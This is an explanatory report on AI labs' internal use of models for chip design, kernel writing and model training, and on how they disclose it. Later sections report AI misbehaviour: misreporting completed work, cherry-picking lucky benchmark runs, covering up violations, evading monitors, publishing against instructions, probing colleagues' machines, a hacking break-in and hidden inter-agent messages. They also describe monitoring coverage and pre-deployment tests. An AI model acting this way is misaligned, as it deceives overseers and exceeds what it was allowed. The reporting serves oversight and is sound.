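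In September 2023, *Nature* added a note telling readers that it was investigating the paper. It also began a second round of peer review and retracted a commentary it had published alongside the paper. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum in which the researchers gave more detail about their method. Goldie and colleagues quote a private message in which an editor told them that little in the paper needed correcting.

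This clears the paper as far as the journal is concerned, but does not settle how AlphaChip compares with other tools. Markov was not persuaded and published a further version of his critique, *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024.

### The retest of 2025

The San Diego team repeated its study with Google's objections in mind. A peer-reviewed journal accepted the resulting paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025.

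This time the team started from a network that Google had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks and released in August 2024. The team ran 256 experience collectors, doubled the recommended amount of training and added designs for seven-nanometre processes. It also improved its version of annealing, now running 80 copies in parallel and regularly replacing the rest with copies of the eight best.

The team tested three designs in each of three manufacturing processes, for nine cases in all. It then completed each layout with commercial software so it could measure the actual wires as well as the proxy cost. The table shows the results for the two larger designs at seven nanometres. "Delay" is the total time, in nanoseconds (ns), by which signals miss their deadlines. Lower numbers are better in every column.

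| | BlackParrot: wire | BlackParrot: delay | BlackParrot: hours | MemPool Group: wire | MemPool Group: delay | MemPool Group: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 8.88 m | 1,449 ns | 58 | 27.21 m | 629 ns | 113 |
| Simulated annealing | 7.27 m | 425 ns | 10 | 26.90 m | 941 ns | 10 |
| RePlAce | 6.72 m | 590 ns | 0.2 | 26.24 m | 820 ns | 0.6 |
| Cadence | 6.10 m | 240 ns | 0.7 | 23.26 m | 225 ns | 1.1 |
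| Human experts | 6.52 m | 357 ns | under 12 | 24.57 m | 193 ns | under 12 |

In the nine cases, annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven and a lower proxy cost in six, but AlphaChip did better on delay in most. The Cadence tool produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in all nine, though AlphaChip had less delay in three. AlphaChip also needed far more computing. For BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, it used about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with 896 for annealing and fewer than three for the Cadence tool.

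The team's run of AlphaChip on Google's own seven-nanometre version of Ariane reached a proxy cost of 0.761. This was better than the 0.787 that Google had published, which suggests that the team had trained AlphaChip properly. Annealing reached 0.750, with estimated wires about 14% shorter than AlphaChip's. The team then combined four copies of the design into a block with 532 macros, because Google says it has used AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500. Annealing again gave the better result, and took 10 hours compared with AlphaChip's 189.

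Pre-training helped, but less than Google had claimed. On the Ariane designs, a network trained from scratch reached a good layout about as quickly as a pre-trained one. On the 532-macro block, only the pre-trained network succeeded.

The *Nature* paper drew a lot of criticism for not mentioning that the system used positions from a commercial tool when it grouped the standard cells. In 2023 the San Diego team found that these positions could shorten the wires by up to 10%. The new tests also supported Google on this point, because leaving the positions out made little difference with the newer code.

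The proxy cost itself is a more basic problem. The team took 30 good AlphaChip layouts for Ariane and checked whether those with lower proxy costs also made better chips. The proxy cost scored 0.40 for wire length but only 0.09 for total delay, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between two rankings and 0 is none. Goldie and colleagues had answered an earlier version of this criticism by pointing out that language models also train on a rough substitute for the real goal, guessing the next word. That is a fair defence of proxies in general, but the weak correlation with delay means that a network can get better at lowering this proxy cost without making the chip much faster.

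Cheng and colleagues have a stake in the outcome too. Andrew Kahng, a senior member of the team, helped create RePlAce and had reviewed the *Nature* paper before publication. Their tests used half as many collectors and graphics processors as Google's and left out a newer option in Google's code that places the standard cells with better software. They also had no TPU blocks to test. However, their scripts and most of their data are public, and other researchers have repeated the annealing results. On public designs, the evidence now clearly favours the critics.

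As of November 2025, they knew of no successful reproduction of the *Nature* results by others. AlphaChip has also had little support from the wider field. Markov notes that no reinforcement learning method finished in the top five of an open research contest in 2023.

### What the finished chips prove

A layout reaches tape-out only if it satisfies the engineers who would be blamed for a bad chip. Goldie and colleagues say the TPU team took a long time to trust AlphaChip's layouts, even when the layouts were better than human experts' on the team's own measures. The team then used more of them in each TPU generation. So AlphaChip is good enough for production at Google, and it probably saves the engineers some work.

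Google's use of AlphaChip layouts in its chips does not prove that AlphaChip was the best tool available. Markov suggests that Google may have been "dogfooding", the common practice of using a company's own product even when it is somewhat inferior, perhaps on blocks that do not limit the chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, arguing that Google cares far more about a multi-billion-dollar chip programme than about a research paper. The growing number of AlphaChip layouts supports them, since engineers would be unlikely to keep adding layouts that made their chips worse. But a layout can be adequate even if simulated annealing would have produced an equally good one much faster.

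Markov also suggests that AlphaChip might be more useful in chip designers' daily work than in a test where every design is new, which would reconcile the two sides. Designers revise a block many times before tape-out, and Google's own follow-up research found that pre-training helped most when it used earlier versions of the same block. Outsiders cannot check Markov's suggestion without access to those revisions.

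It is also unclear how much of a finished layout comes from AlphaChip. *A2Perf* (2025), which uses Google's code as one of its tests for AI agents, explains that chip designers refine such a system's layouts by hand. Google has not said how much its engineers changed the layouts in the timeline. MediaTek's use of the method is some evidence for it, because an outside company had no reason to protect Google's reputation. But MediaTek combined the method with other techniques, and its endorsement on Google DeepMind's website includes no measurements.

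To settle the matter, someone would have to run AlphaChip, annealing and a current commercial tool on the same TPU blocks. Google could run this comparison and let outside experts inspect the results, if the software companies agreed.

### AlphaEvolve's arithmetic circuit

AlphaEvolve has contributed to TPUs at an earlier stage of design, when engineers write the Verilog code. Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had removed unneeded bits from a matrix multiplication circuit for a forthcoming TPU.

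A circuit can have bits it doesn't need. Suppose it multiplies eight pairs of whole numbers between −128 and 127 and adds the products. The largest possible product is 16,384, so the largest possible total is 131,072, which fits in a 19-bit signed number. If the circuit stores the total in 32 bits, 13 of them take up space and power unnecessarily.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI agent that made this kind of change to an openly available design, an 8 × 8 grid of such multipliers with 32-bit outputs. The agent narrowed the running totals to 16–19 bits and reorganised how data moved through the grid. Together, the changes cut the energy for each multiplication by 78%. Google has not published corresponding figures for AlphaEvolve's circuit.

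Removing bits is risky because the resulting errors can be extremely rare. With 18 bits instead of 19, the circuit in the example would fail for only one combination of inputs, when all sixteen numbers are −128. A random test would have one chance in 2^128 of hitting it.

Engineers can rule out such errors with equivalence checking. The software writes the statement "some input makes the old and new circuits give different outputs" as a logical formula, and a solver searches for values that make it true. For the 18-bit circuit, it would return the sixteen −128s. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the two circuits give the same output for every input. Large multipliers can be too complex for a solver to check whole, so engineers often split the proof into smaller parts.

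An equivalence proof would show that AlphaEvolve's change preserves the circuit's function, but not that it saves anything. The proof also wouldn't detect mistakes already in the original circuit. If some bits are unneeded only because the rest of the chip never sends certain values, the proof depends on that assumption. No comparable proof exists for a floorplan, where the question is how good the layout is.

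Google DeepMind's white paper says that TPU designers confirmed this change was correct and that changes must pass "robust verification methods", which it does not specify. An outsider would need both versions of the Verilog code to repeat the check, and Google has published neither. Someone with the finished chip could test whether it multiplies correctly, but could not find out which bits AlphaEvolve had removed.

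The white paper calls the change a simple rewrite and says the software that converts Verilog into logic gates had independently found the same improvement. The finished chip might therefore have been just as efficient without AlphaEvolve, although engineers benefit from cleaner code earlier in the process.

Google's claims were much bolder in May 2026, when Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, said AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google had built it into the silicon of those chips. This sounds like more than the simple rewrite of 2025, but Google DeepMind did not say whether it was the same circuit. It also did not name the chip, give a tape-out date or say how much space or power the circuit saves.

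## Kernel, training and chip tools at Meta and OpenAI

Meta and OpenAI also use AI to improve the hardware and software that run their models. Meta described its work in a long engineering paper that includes test results, slow cases and some code. OpenAI mentioned similar work in a product launch, on its podcast and in a chip announcement, but gave very few figures.

### How Meta's KernelEvolve writes kernels

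Meta uses more than 1,500 AI models to choose advertisements. They run on chips from NVIDIA and AMD and on Meta's own chip, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA). A kernel that is fast on one chip may be slow on another or fail completely, and an expert needs two to eight weeks to write a good version for each chip. If a kernel is missing, Meta may have to do part of the work on separate servers, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds to a request that should take less than 100.

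Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *KernelEvolve*, describe the system Meta built to write these kernels automatically. They updated the paper in July 2026 to accompany a version for the International Symposium on Computer Architecture, a peer-reviewed conference. KernelEvolve works by trial and error, much as AlphaEvolve does:

1. An engineer names the operation, the chip and the speed to aim for.
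2. KernelEvolve looks up advice in a library of at least 100 documents about the chips, and may start from an earlier kernel for a similar operation.
3. A language model writes a candidate, usually in Triton, a programming language for kernels that works on all three makes of chip.
4. KernelEvolve runs the candidate and an ordinary version on the same inputs. The ordinary version uses PyTorch, a popular software library for building AI models. A candidate that crashes or gives wrong results scores 0. Otherwise its score is PyTorch's running time divided by its own, so a score of 2 means twice as fast.
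5. Measuring tools record where the chip loses time, and a language model writes a report on the likely causes.
6. KernelEvolve develops the most promising candidates further. It stops when it reaches the target, uses up its budget or makes no more progress.

The documents matter most for MTIA. Its design is proprietary, so language models were trained on hardly any code for it. Without the documents, the models write code meant for graphics processors, which fails on MTIA or gives wrong results.

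KernelEvolve can write code using Meta's own CWM and Llama models, but also Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, so this internal system may depend on a competitor's commercial product. A disclosure rule limited to AI companies' internal use of their own models would not cover this kind of work.

### What Meta tested on public problems

Liao and colleagues checked KernelEvolve's accuracy on two public sets of problems. The first has 160 basic PyTorch operations, such as addition and cosine. KernelEvolve wrote three kernels for each operation, one each for an NVIDIA, an AMD and an MTIA chip, and all 480 gave correct results. It also passed all 250 problems in KernelBench, a set from Stanford University that ranges from single operations to large parts of a model.

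A kernel counts as correct if its results are close enough to PyTorch's, since different ways of doing the same calculation can round differently. In one of the paper's tests, where the expected answer is 2, the kernel's result can differ by up to about 0.0011 and still pass. *KernelEvolve* (2026), a post on Meta's engineering blog, instead claims "bitwise accuracy", which would mean every digit matches.

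The blog post also says that all the KernelBench kernels were faster than the PyTorch versions, but the paper reports only that they were correct. Liao and colleagues plot the search for six of the basic operations, and KernelEvolve beat PyTorch on only four. Its cosine kernel was about three times as fast as PyTorch's, while its addition kernel ran at 0.7 times PyTorch's speed.

Anyone can try another kernel-writing system on these problems. Repeating Meta's own result would require KernelEvolve or the kernels it wrote, plus an MTIA chip for a third of the 480 tests. It is also unknown how much language-model use the perfect scores required. The six plotted searches ran for 50 steps each, and Liao and colleagues leave measuring the use per kernel to future work.

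### Speed-ups on Meta's own workloads

The most impressive speed figures come from private workloads. Liao and colleagues report kernels between 1.25 and 17 times as fast as PyTorch's. The detailed results later in the paper show how much these figures depend on the conditions:

| Kernel | Headline speed-up | Results under other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MapId, which converts ID numbers | 4.1× on an older MTIA chip | At most 1.36× on the newer MTIA v3, and 0.8× for the largest input |
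| PFFN, part of an ad-ranking model | 2.5× | 1.2–1.4× at the input sizes Meta uses in production |
| Batch Event Truncate, which shortens user histories | 9.8× | 1.4–2.0× in most tests where there was something to cut; 2× in a production benchmark |

MapId replaces each ID with its position in a list. If the list is 100, 200, 300, 400, 500, the ID 300 becomes 3, and an unknown ID such as 999 becomes 0. On the older MTIA chip, PyTorch lacked several of the operations this requires and had to pass work to an ordinary processor, which made it an easy baseline to beat. The 9.8× speedup for Batch Event Truncate comes from a test in which the histories were already short enough to need no truncation.

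One row of the results for Batch Event Truncate gives a speed-up of 1.0×, but the published running times were 0.148 milliseconds for PyTorch and 0.313 for the new kernel, which makes the new kernel less than half as fast. Liao and colleagues may have been allowing for the fallback that Meta uses in production, which switches to the standard version when a new kernel is slower.

They also printed the full code of one kernel. It performs a one-dimensional convolution, which slides a small window along a sequence, such as a user's recent actions, and summarises what it finds. PyTorch needs five separate kernels for this, mostly because it rearranges the data before and after the calculation. KernelEvolve's version needs two, which saves a lot of reading and writing in memory. Liao and colleagues compared it with PyTorch's standard method and with a well-known faster workaround:

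| Chip | Speed-up over the standard method | Speed-up over the workaround |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 1.77× | 1.35× |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2.30× | 1.62× |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75× | 1.25× |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54× | 1.06× |
| MTIA v3 | 6.54× | 4.71× |

The second column of figures is the fairer test because a competent engineer would already be using the workaround. KernelEvolve's gains are largest on Meta's own chip, where the standard software is least mature. The kernel is highly specialised, and on a much larger input outside Meta's specification it ran at about half the speed of the workaround.

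This is the one production result that outsiders can come close to repeating. The code includes the test script and generates artificial data with the same average and spread as Meta's confidential data. Liao and colleagues picked the kernel at random from several good ones and say the artificial data gives equivalent speed-ups. Anyone with an H100 can run the test, although Meta's internal version of Triton differs slightly from the public one.

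Meta's blog post gives two figures for whole models, which matter more than figures for single kernels. KernelEvolve let an ad model called Andromeda handle over 60% more requests on NVIDIA chips, and sped up the training of another ad model on MTIA by over 25%. A 60% increase would let Meta serve the same requests with 37.5% fewer chips. The gain is more impressive because the comparison was with a version that engineers had already optimised, but the post does not explain how Meta measured it or how much of Meta's advertising runs on Andromeda.

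Liao and colleagues say KernelEvolve runs continuously in production and writes kernels for hundreds of models, but they give no start date. A time stamp in the printed code shows that KernelEvolve was running on 21 November 2025, shortly before the paper first appeared in December, but that run may have been a test. The blog post calls the finished kernels ready for production and does not mention human review. Google DeepMind, by contrast, said human experts had confirmed AlphaEvolve's FlashAttention code.

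### Codex in OpenAI's training runs

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex, on 5 February 2026. The company wrote in its launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), that its research team had used Codex "to monitor and debug the training run for this release". Charnock and colleagues quote this with the ending "for Codex releases", which suggests a regular practice, whereas the launch post describes a single release.

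OpenAI also says that Codex tracked patterns during training, suggested fixes and built software that let researchers compare the new model's behaviour with that of earlier ones. According to the company, engineers used Codex to find out why a cache was working poorly, and a data scientist used it to summarise thousands of data points from early testing in under three minutes.

Those three minutes are the only measure of Codex's speed in this work. OpenAI does not say how many faults Codex found in the training run, how many of them engineers would have missed, or how much time it saved. OpenAI also says in the post that GPT-5.3-Codex runs 25% faster for users, but credits this to better infrastructure without saying whether Codex contributed.

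OpenAI calls GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Its examples support a more modest claim, that staff used early versions of the model to help improve and release later ones. The post's phrase "monitor and debug" could cover anything from reading error logs to rewriting the training code, which carry very different risks. OpenAI does not say in the post what access Codex had or whether a person approved its changes.

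These details matter even more for another claim in the post, that GPT-5.3-Codex was helping during the launch by "dynamically scaling GPU clusters" as demand rose and fell. Taken literally, this means a general model was adjusting the computing capacity behind a live product. It could also mean that the model had written a script for engineers to run. A script, like AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, would need far less supervision than a model making the decisions itself.

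### OpenAI's models in the design of its own chip

In October 2025 OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced a plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of jointly developed AI chips and networking equipment. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in *OpenAI x Broadcom* (2025), an episode of the company's podcast published on 13 October, that OpenAI had applied its own models to the chip's design. He said the models achieved "massive area reductions" in components that people had already optimised, as quoted in Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*.

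A smaller circuit is cheaper to make or leaves room for other circuits, so this could be valuable. But the quoted remarks include no percentage, and Brockman was talking about components. If a component takes up 5% of a chip and a model makes it 20% smaller, the whole chip shrinks by only 1%.

OpenAI presented the chip, called Jalapeño, on 24 June 2026. It is for inference (running finished models), not training. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI did the core design and planned to start using the chip for customers' queries later that year.

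OpenAI (2026) says that Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which the company believes is a record for a chip of this kind. One heading in the announcement describes the nine months as "accelerated by OpenAI models", but the text below it also credits Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between hardware and software engineers, and says the models were used for "parts of the design and optimization process". The announcement does not name those parts or estimate how long the work would have taken without the models.

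OpenAI adds that these are the same models it offers to users, so the chip project is not evidence of a more capable secret model. It also promised a technical report on Jalapeño's performance, but performance figures would not show how much the models contributed compared with the engineers.

The dates suggest a short disclosure lag. OpenAI had working samples by 24 June 2026, and the nine months of design work ended before then, so the work must have begun before 24 September 2025. Brockman mentioned the use of AI in October 2025, probably while the work was still under way. Google waited more than a year to disclose AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, but it published the rule itself.

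### What each form of disclosure lets a reader check

The companies' disclosures differ mainly in how much a reader can test:

| Form | Examples | What a reader can check | What a reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering paper | KernelEvolve; Google DeepMind's white paper on AlphaEvolve | The method, any published code, and whether the figures agree with each other | Results on private data, and the extent of production use |
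| Launch post or announcement | GPT-5.3-Codex; Jalapeño; Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve update of May 2026 | The date of the claim and its exact wording | Whether the AI made a measurable difference |
| Passing remark | Brockman on area reductions; Jeff Dean on AlphaEvolve's "counterintuitive" circuit | That a senior person made the claim | Nearly everything else, including which part of the chip the speaker meant |

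Google appears in all three rows. It published code for AlphaChip and for the scheduling rule, but little more than percentages for its later results. Meta makes stronger claims in its blog post than in its paper. The most detailed account available is therefore a better guide to a particular claim than the company's reputation for openness.

Papers are biased because companies choose which projects to write up and researchers like to present successes. Launch posts have a more direct bias. When OpenAI says that Codex sped up its research, it is also advertising Codex to other companies' engineers. The claim may still be true, and OpenAI's staff are well placed to judge, but customers have good reason to ask for figures.

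Some of those figures would reveal very little to competitors. OpenAI could give the percentage change in the area of one chip component after a model's changes without publishing the circuit. It could also report how many faults Codex flagged in the training run and how many of them engineers confirmed.

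## Claude Mythos Preview inside Anthropic

Anthropic published far more about its internal use of Claude Mythos Preview than OpenAI did about Codex in its GPT-5.3-Codex launch post. Anthropic gave the date staff began using the model, described a test it had run beforehand and admitted what the test had missed. Most of this comes from its *System Card* (2026), which is about 245 pages long and dated 7 April 2026. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the same day, assessing whether the model might act against its developer's intentions and do serious harm.

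### From first use to public account

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic makes an early version available to its staff | 0 |
| 26 March | Fortune reports on leaked draft announcements, and Anthropic confirms that the model exists | 30 |
| 7 April | Anthropic publishes the system card and opens the model to selected partners | 42 |

Training was still going on when staff got access. Anthropic says it adjusted the training several times because of behaviour it had seen in the model, including during internal use. Training probably ended between 24 February and 26 March. The best evidence for this is the leaked draft, which The Decoder reported included the line "We have finished training a new AI model: Claude Mythos". The draft isn't conclusive, because companies write announcements in advance, and Anthropic's spokesperson still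 spoke of "developing" the model on 26 March.

The Fortune article *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two security researchers had separately found the drafts in Anthropic's misconfigured content management system. Anthropic closed off access after Fortune alerted it. A spokesperson said the model was the most capable Anthropic had built and that a small group of early-access customers was testing it. The statement, as Nolan quotes it, does not mention the staff who had been using the model for a month.

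The public learned of Claude Mythos Preview after 30 days but had no account of its internal use until day 42. The equivalent delay for AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule was more than a year.

The leak revealed the model's existence 12 days before the system card did. Anthropic probably would have announced the model anyway, since the draft already had headings and a publication date. Outsiders can't tell whether the leak changed the launch date.

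The drafts also gave a commercial reason for a slow release. According to The Decoder, they described the model as very expensive to run and said Anthropic wanted to make it "much more efficient before any general release". In the card, Anthropic attributes its decision to limit access largely to the model's hacking skills. Both reasons can be true, but the card's explanation doesn't mention cost.

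### The 24-hour test

Anthropic used to let staff work with a new version of a model as soon as it did well enough on tests during training. The version could go straight into tools such as Claude Code, where a model runs commands and edits files. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic first kept it out of these tools for 24 hours and gave access only to a small group of testers.

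Staff from several teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, including:

- simulated situations in which another AI model tried to provoke misconduct, with one variant in which researchers suppressed the model's awareness that it might be in a test;
- checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities;
- a replay of a week's worth of real requests that staff had made to coding agents;
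- attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The testers found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and it refused to steal the weights or keys even under pressure. They also found it was better than its predecessor at carrying out a secret task without a monitoring system detecting it. It sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had not, or submitted mathematical proofs it had recognised as wrong. The team recommended going ahead, and Anthropic's research leaders reviewed the recommendation before they lifted the block.

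Anthropic acknowledges that the test missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only after staff began using the model. The company counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions.

Some of this behaviour was too rare for a one-day test. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of the model covering up a violation in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. At a rate of exactly one in a million, a random sample would need about three million transcripts to have a 95% chance of including a case. Tests designed to provoke misconduct can improve those odds, but Anthropic says its automated tester struggles to imitate long working sessions. The group of testers was also kept small, so they gave the model fewer kinds of task than it would get in normal use. The deadline led the team to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

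The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before deployment remains necessary but cannot be the main means of control. Anthropic's experience supports this, since a 24-hour test could have stopped a model that readily stole its own weights but couldn't show how a model would behave over weeks of varied work. Anthropic plans to repeat the test for future models, rehearse it on an earlier version, and run more assessments inside the tools that staff use.

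### What staff used the model for

According to Anthropic, staff used Mythos Preview in research and development, model training, security and the safeguards on the company's products. They relied on it heavily for coding and generating data, often on tasks that took hours or a day, and sometimes with little human involvement. The model did not have permission to manage access controls, the settings that determine who may use which system.

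Anthropic does not list the systems Mythos Preview could reach. Its risk analysis considers six ways a misaligned model could do lasting damage from inside the company, such as hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of later models. Anthropic says Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the actions involved, and that limits on its access do not rule out any of the six. The model must therefore have worked close to important code and training data.

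Two examples in the card show staff using the model for the kind of performance work that AlphaEvolve and KernelEvolve do. In one, an employee asked it for a tutorial on adapting optimisations for graphics processors to a different AI chip. The employee twice asked the model to check its facts, but still caught four factual errors. In the other, the model reported that a training run had finished because it mistook the run's target for its progress so far.

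In the other, an employee asked the model to improve the performance of some code. The model ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them repeats of identical code to get a lucky measurement. The typical running time was 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded a run of 7.473 as a new best, an apparent gain of 1.4% from chance alone. Repeating runs in this way would inflate any published speed-up that relied on the best run instead of the typical one.

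Anthropic chose these examples to show how the model falls short of the company's researchers and engineers, so they are not evidence of its usual quality. Staff feedback was favourable overall. Employees found that the model completed harder tasks than earlier models and did so more reliably. Their most common complaint about the final version was that it kept working on a task when it should have waited for a person.

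The card also gives few numbers on internal use. Anthropic says staff used the model "widely" but doesn't say how many people used it or how many hours they spent with it. Either figure would help outsiders distinguish a trial by enthusiasts from a tool the whole company depended on, while revealing little to competitors about how the model works.

### How much of its work Anthropic checked

Anthropic is more specific about monitoring. Two automated monitors, both based on the older model Claude Opus 4.6, read records of what Mythos Preview had done. One reads only the model's output, including its written reasoning. The other also reads the request, and it looks at everything the first monitor flags. For most staff, they cover the following:

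| Type of internal use | Share that a monitor reads |
|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from the most common agent tools | All |
| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Actions in the most common agent tools, together with the request | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use, together with the request | 0.2% |
| All traffic, together with the request | A further 0.02% |

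Most tasks involve many actions, so the 25% sample of actions covers more than 25% of tasks. If the monitor picks actions independently, it has a 94% chance of reading at least one action in a ten-action task. Coverage is much lower elsewhere, and most of the company's tests and the model's training fall outside this system. Anthropic uses separate checks for training.

The second monitor flags about 1% of the exchanges it reads, and a filter discards 95% of those flags, leaving roughly one in 2,000 exchanges. Other software summarises these, and researchers examine about 50 cases a week by hand. Anthropic doesn't disclose the total volume of use, so outsiders can't work out what share of the model's work those 50 cases represent.

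These monitors look for misconduct after it has happened. The staff who asked for the work are responsible for checking it for ordinary mistakes. Anthropic says they "usually review" it because they know the errors the model tends to make, but does not say how much code or data went into use without a person reading it.

Anthropic also removed some passages from the public version of the risk update. One detailed weaknesses in the monitoring, and there is good reason to withhold it, because a future model could learn from those details if they appeared in its training data. Anthropic removed others to protect intellectual property. That reason is harder for outsiders to assess, although the company says it will show the full text to some external reviewers.

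### A system card without a general release

Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. About 50 organisations received access, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. Eleven of them, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, work directly with Anthropic in Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix security flaws in widely used software. Partners may use the model only for cybersecurity.

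Understanding AI compares the decision with one from 2019, when OpenAI initially released only a weaker version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It also suggests that companies may routinely keep their best models for themselves. If they do, it matters whether the Mythos Preview card set a precedent for documenting internal models or was published only because outside partners were about to get the model.

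The card's contents support the idea that it sets a precedent. Partners looking for security flaws did not need 40 pages on the model's possible welfare or an appendix on political bias. Anthropic says it thought it important to document the model and learn from it while developing the next generation. The card also includes embarrassing material, such as the failures of the 24-hour test. Other companies will now find it harder to argue that describing an internal model would give away secrets.

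The timing suggests that the partner launch prompted Anthropic to publish the system card. Staff had used the model for six weeks without any public document, and the card appeared on the day the partner programme began. Partners also needed some of the information in it, including Anthropic's warning not to use the model where a reckless action could do damage that would be hard to reverse.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, requires it to publish a discussion of any model it releases that is "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. Mythos Preview met that description, but it is less clear whether Anthropic had "released" it. The card refers in one place to the decision to release the model to a few partners, but a footnote elsewhere states that "the model has not been released". Even if the rule applied,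 a document much shorter than the card would have satisfied it.

The launch therefore best explains when the card appeared, though not its length or candour. Similar information about a model that no outsider can use would be better evidence of a precedent.

### What Anthropic has disclosed since

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an unreleased model that it calls only "Model 2", as well as the later Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE reported on Model 2 in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The *Risk Report* has sections on how it covers unreleased models and on the review before internal deployment, which suggests that the test of February 2026 has become a regular procedure. This supports a precedent more strongly than the Mythos Preview card does, because Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in a periodic report without launching it.

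Outsiders have also heard about unreleased models less systematically. Mills reported in November 2026 that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Such a result gives outsiders an idea of what the model can do, but no information about its access to the company's systems.

Anthropic has even announced a delay to models it had not started training. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that pre-training for the company's next generation of models, the first and longest stage of training, would start in January 2027 instead of November 2026, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. He said Anthropic wanted to protect the models' weights better and raise its alignment standards before then, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

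Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company's responsibility begins in training and extends to its own use of its models. This fits with the 24-hour test and the monitoring of staff use. But the statement is about safety and includes no promise to publish anything.

That omission matters because, according to Mills, people at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. Without a public launch, nothing would prompt a system card. Outsiders would depend on the periodic risk reports, and Anthropic decides how much those contain.

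## Internal use made public by incidents

In 2026 outsiders learned a good deal about unreleased models from incidents in which the models did things their developers had not intended. Some developers disclosed these incidents themselves. In other cases the victim, a head of government or the press disclosed them first.

### A pause that had already ended

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused its staff's access to an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. It then restored limited access for some staff.

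In one case, OpenAI told the model to share an experiment's results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the model published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. When OpenAI tested the new safeguards, the monitor missed some less serious misbehaviour. For example, the model explored, without good reason, other machines assigned to the same employee, and tried unsuccessfully to get into colleagues' machines.

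The public already knew the model existed because OpenAI had announced about two months earlier that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That announcement did not mention any misbehaviour. Transformer calculates that the GitHub posting happened at least ten weeks before OpenAI disclosed it, which puts it no later than 11 May. OpenAI says it began restoring access "several weeks" before 20 July but does not say when the pause started or ended. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether staff were using the model when OpenAI announced the Erdős result.

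The results had been visible on GitHub all along. They were for a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Several contestants saw them before OpenAI closed the posting, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also found and credited the idea when another company tested it on the contest. The unreleased OpenAI model's work had influenced other people's research and a competitor's model before OpenAI explained how it had got onto GitHub.

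OpenAI could have announced the pause without describing the weaknesses in its safeguards, which it had good reason to repair first. The date alone would have revealed little. To its credit, the company withdrew the model although no law required it to. Transformer also quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as Roon, who called the model a "well loved system" and said that removing it had slowed internal work. This is weak evidence that staff had come to rely on it. OpenAI did not say in its post how many people used the model, or for what.

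### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI told the public the next day.

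Hugging Face could reveal the attack, but OpenAI had the records that tied it to a test of hacking ability. The agents taking the test ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual guardrails. The public therefore learned from the incident that OpenAI had a model in-house that was stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol.

In its post of 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no "serious circumvention of safeguards" by the long-horizon model since restoring access. The attack on Hugging Face had taken place a week earlier. The two accounts are consistent, because OpenAI was describing one model in monitored internal use, and the attack came from a test with guardrails removed. But an accurate statement about one kind of internal activity can falsely reassure readers about the rest.

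Some of the behaviour behind the attack was much older. OpenAI reported in August that the agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and that it had accidentally trained the models to cheat and to communicate in this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. A long delay in disclosure may reflect poor monitoring as well as secrecy, because a company can't disclose behaviour it hasn't noticed.

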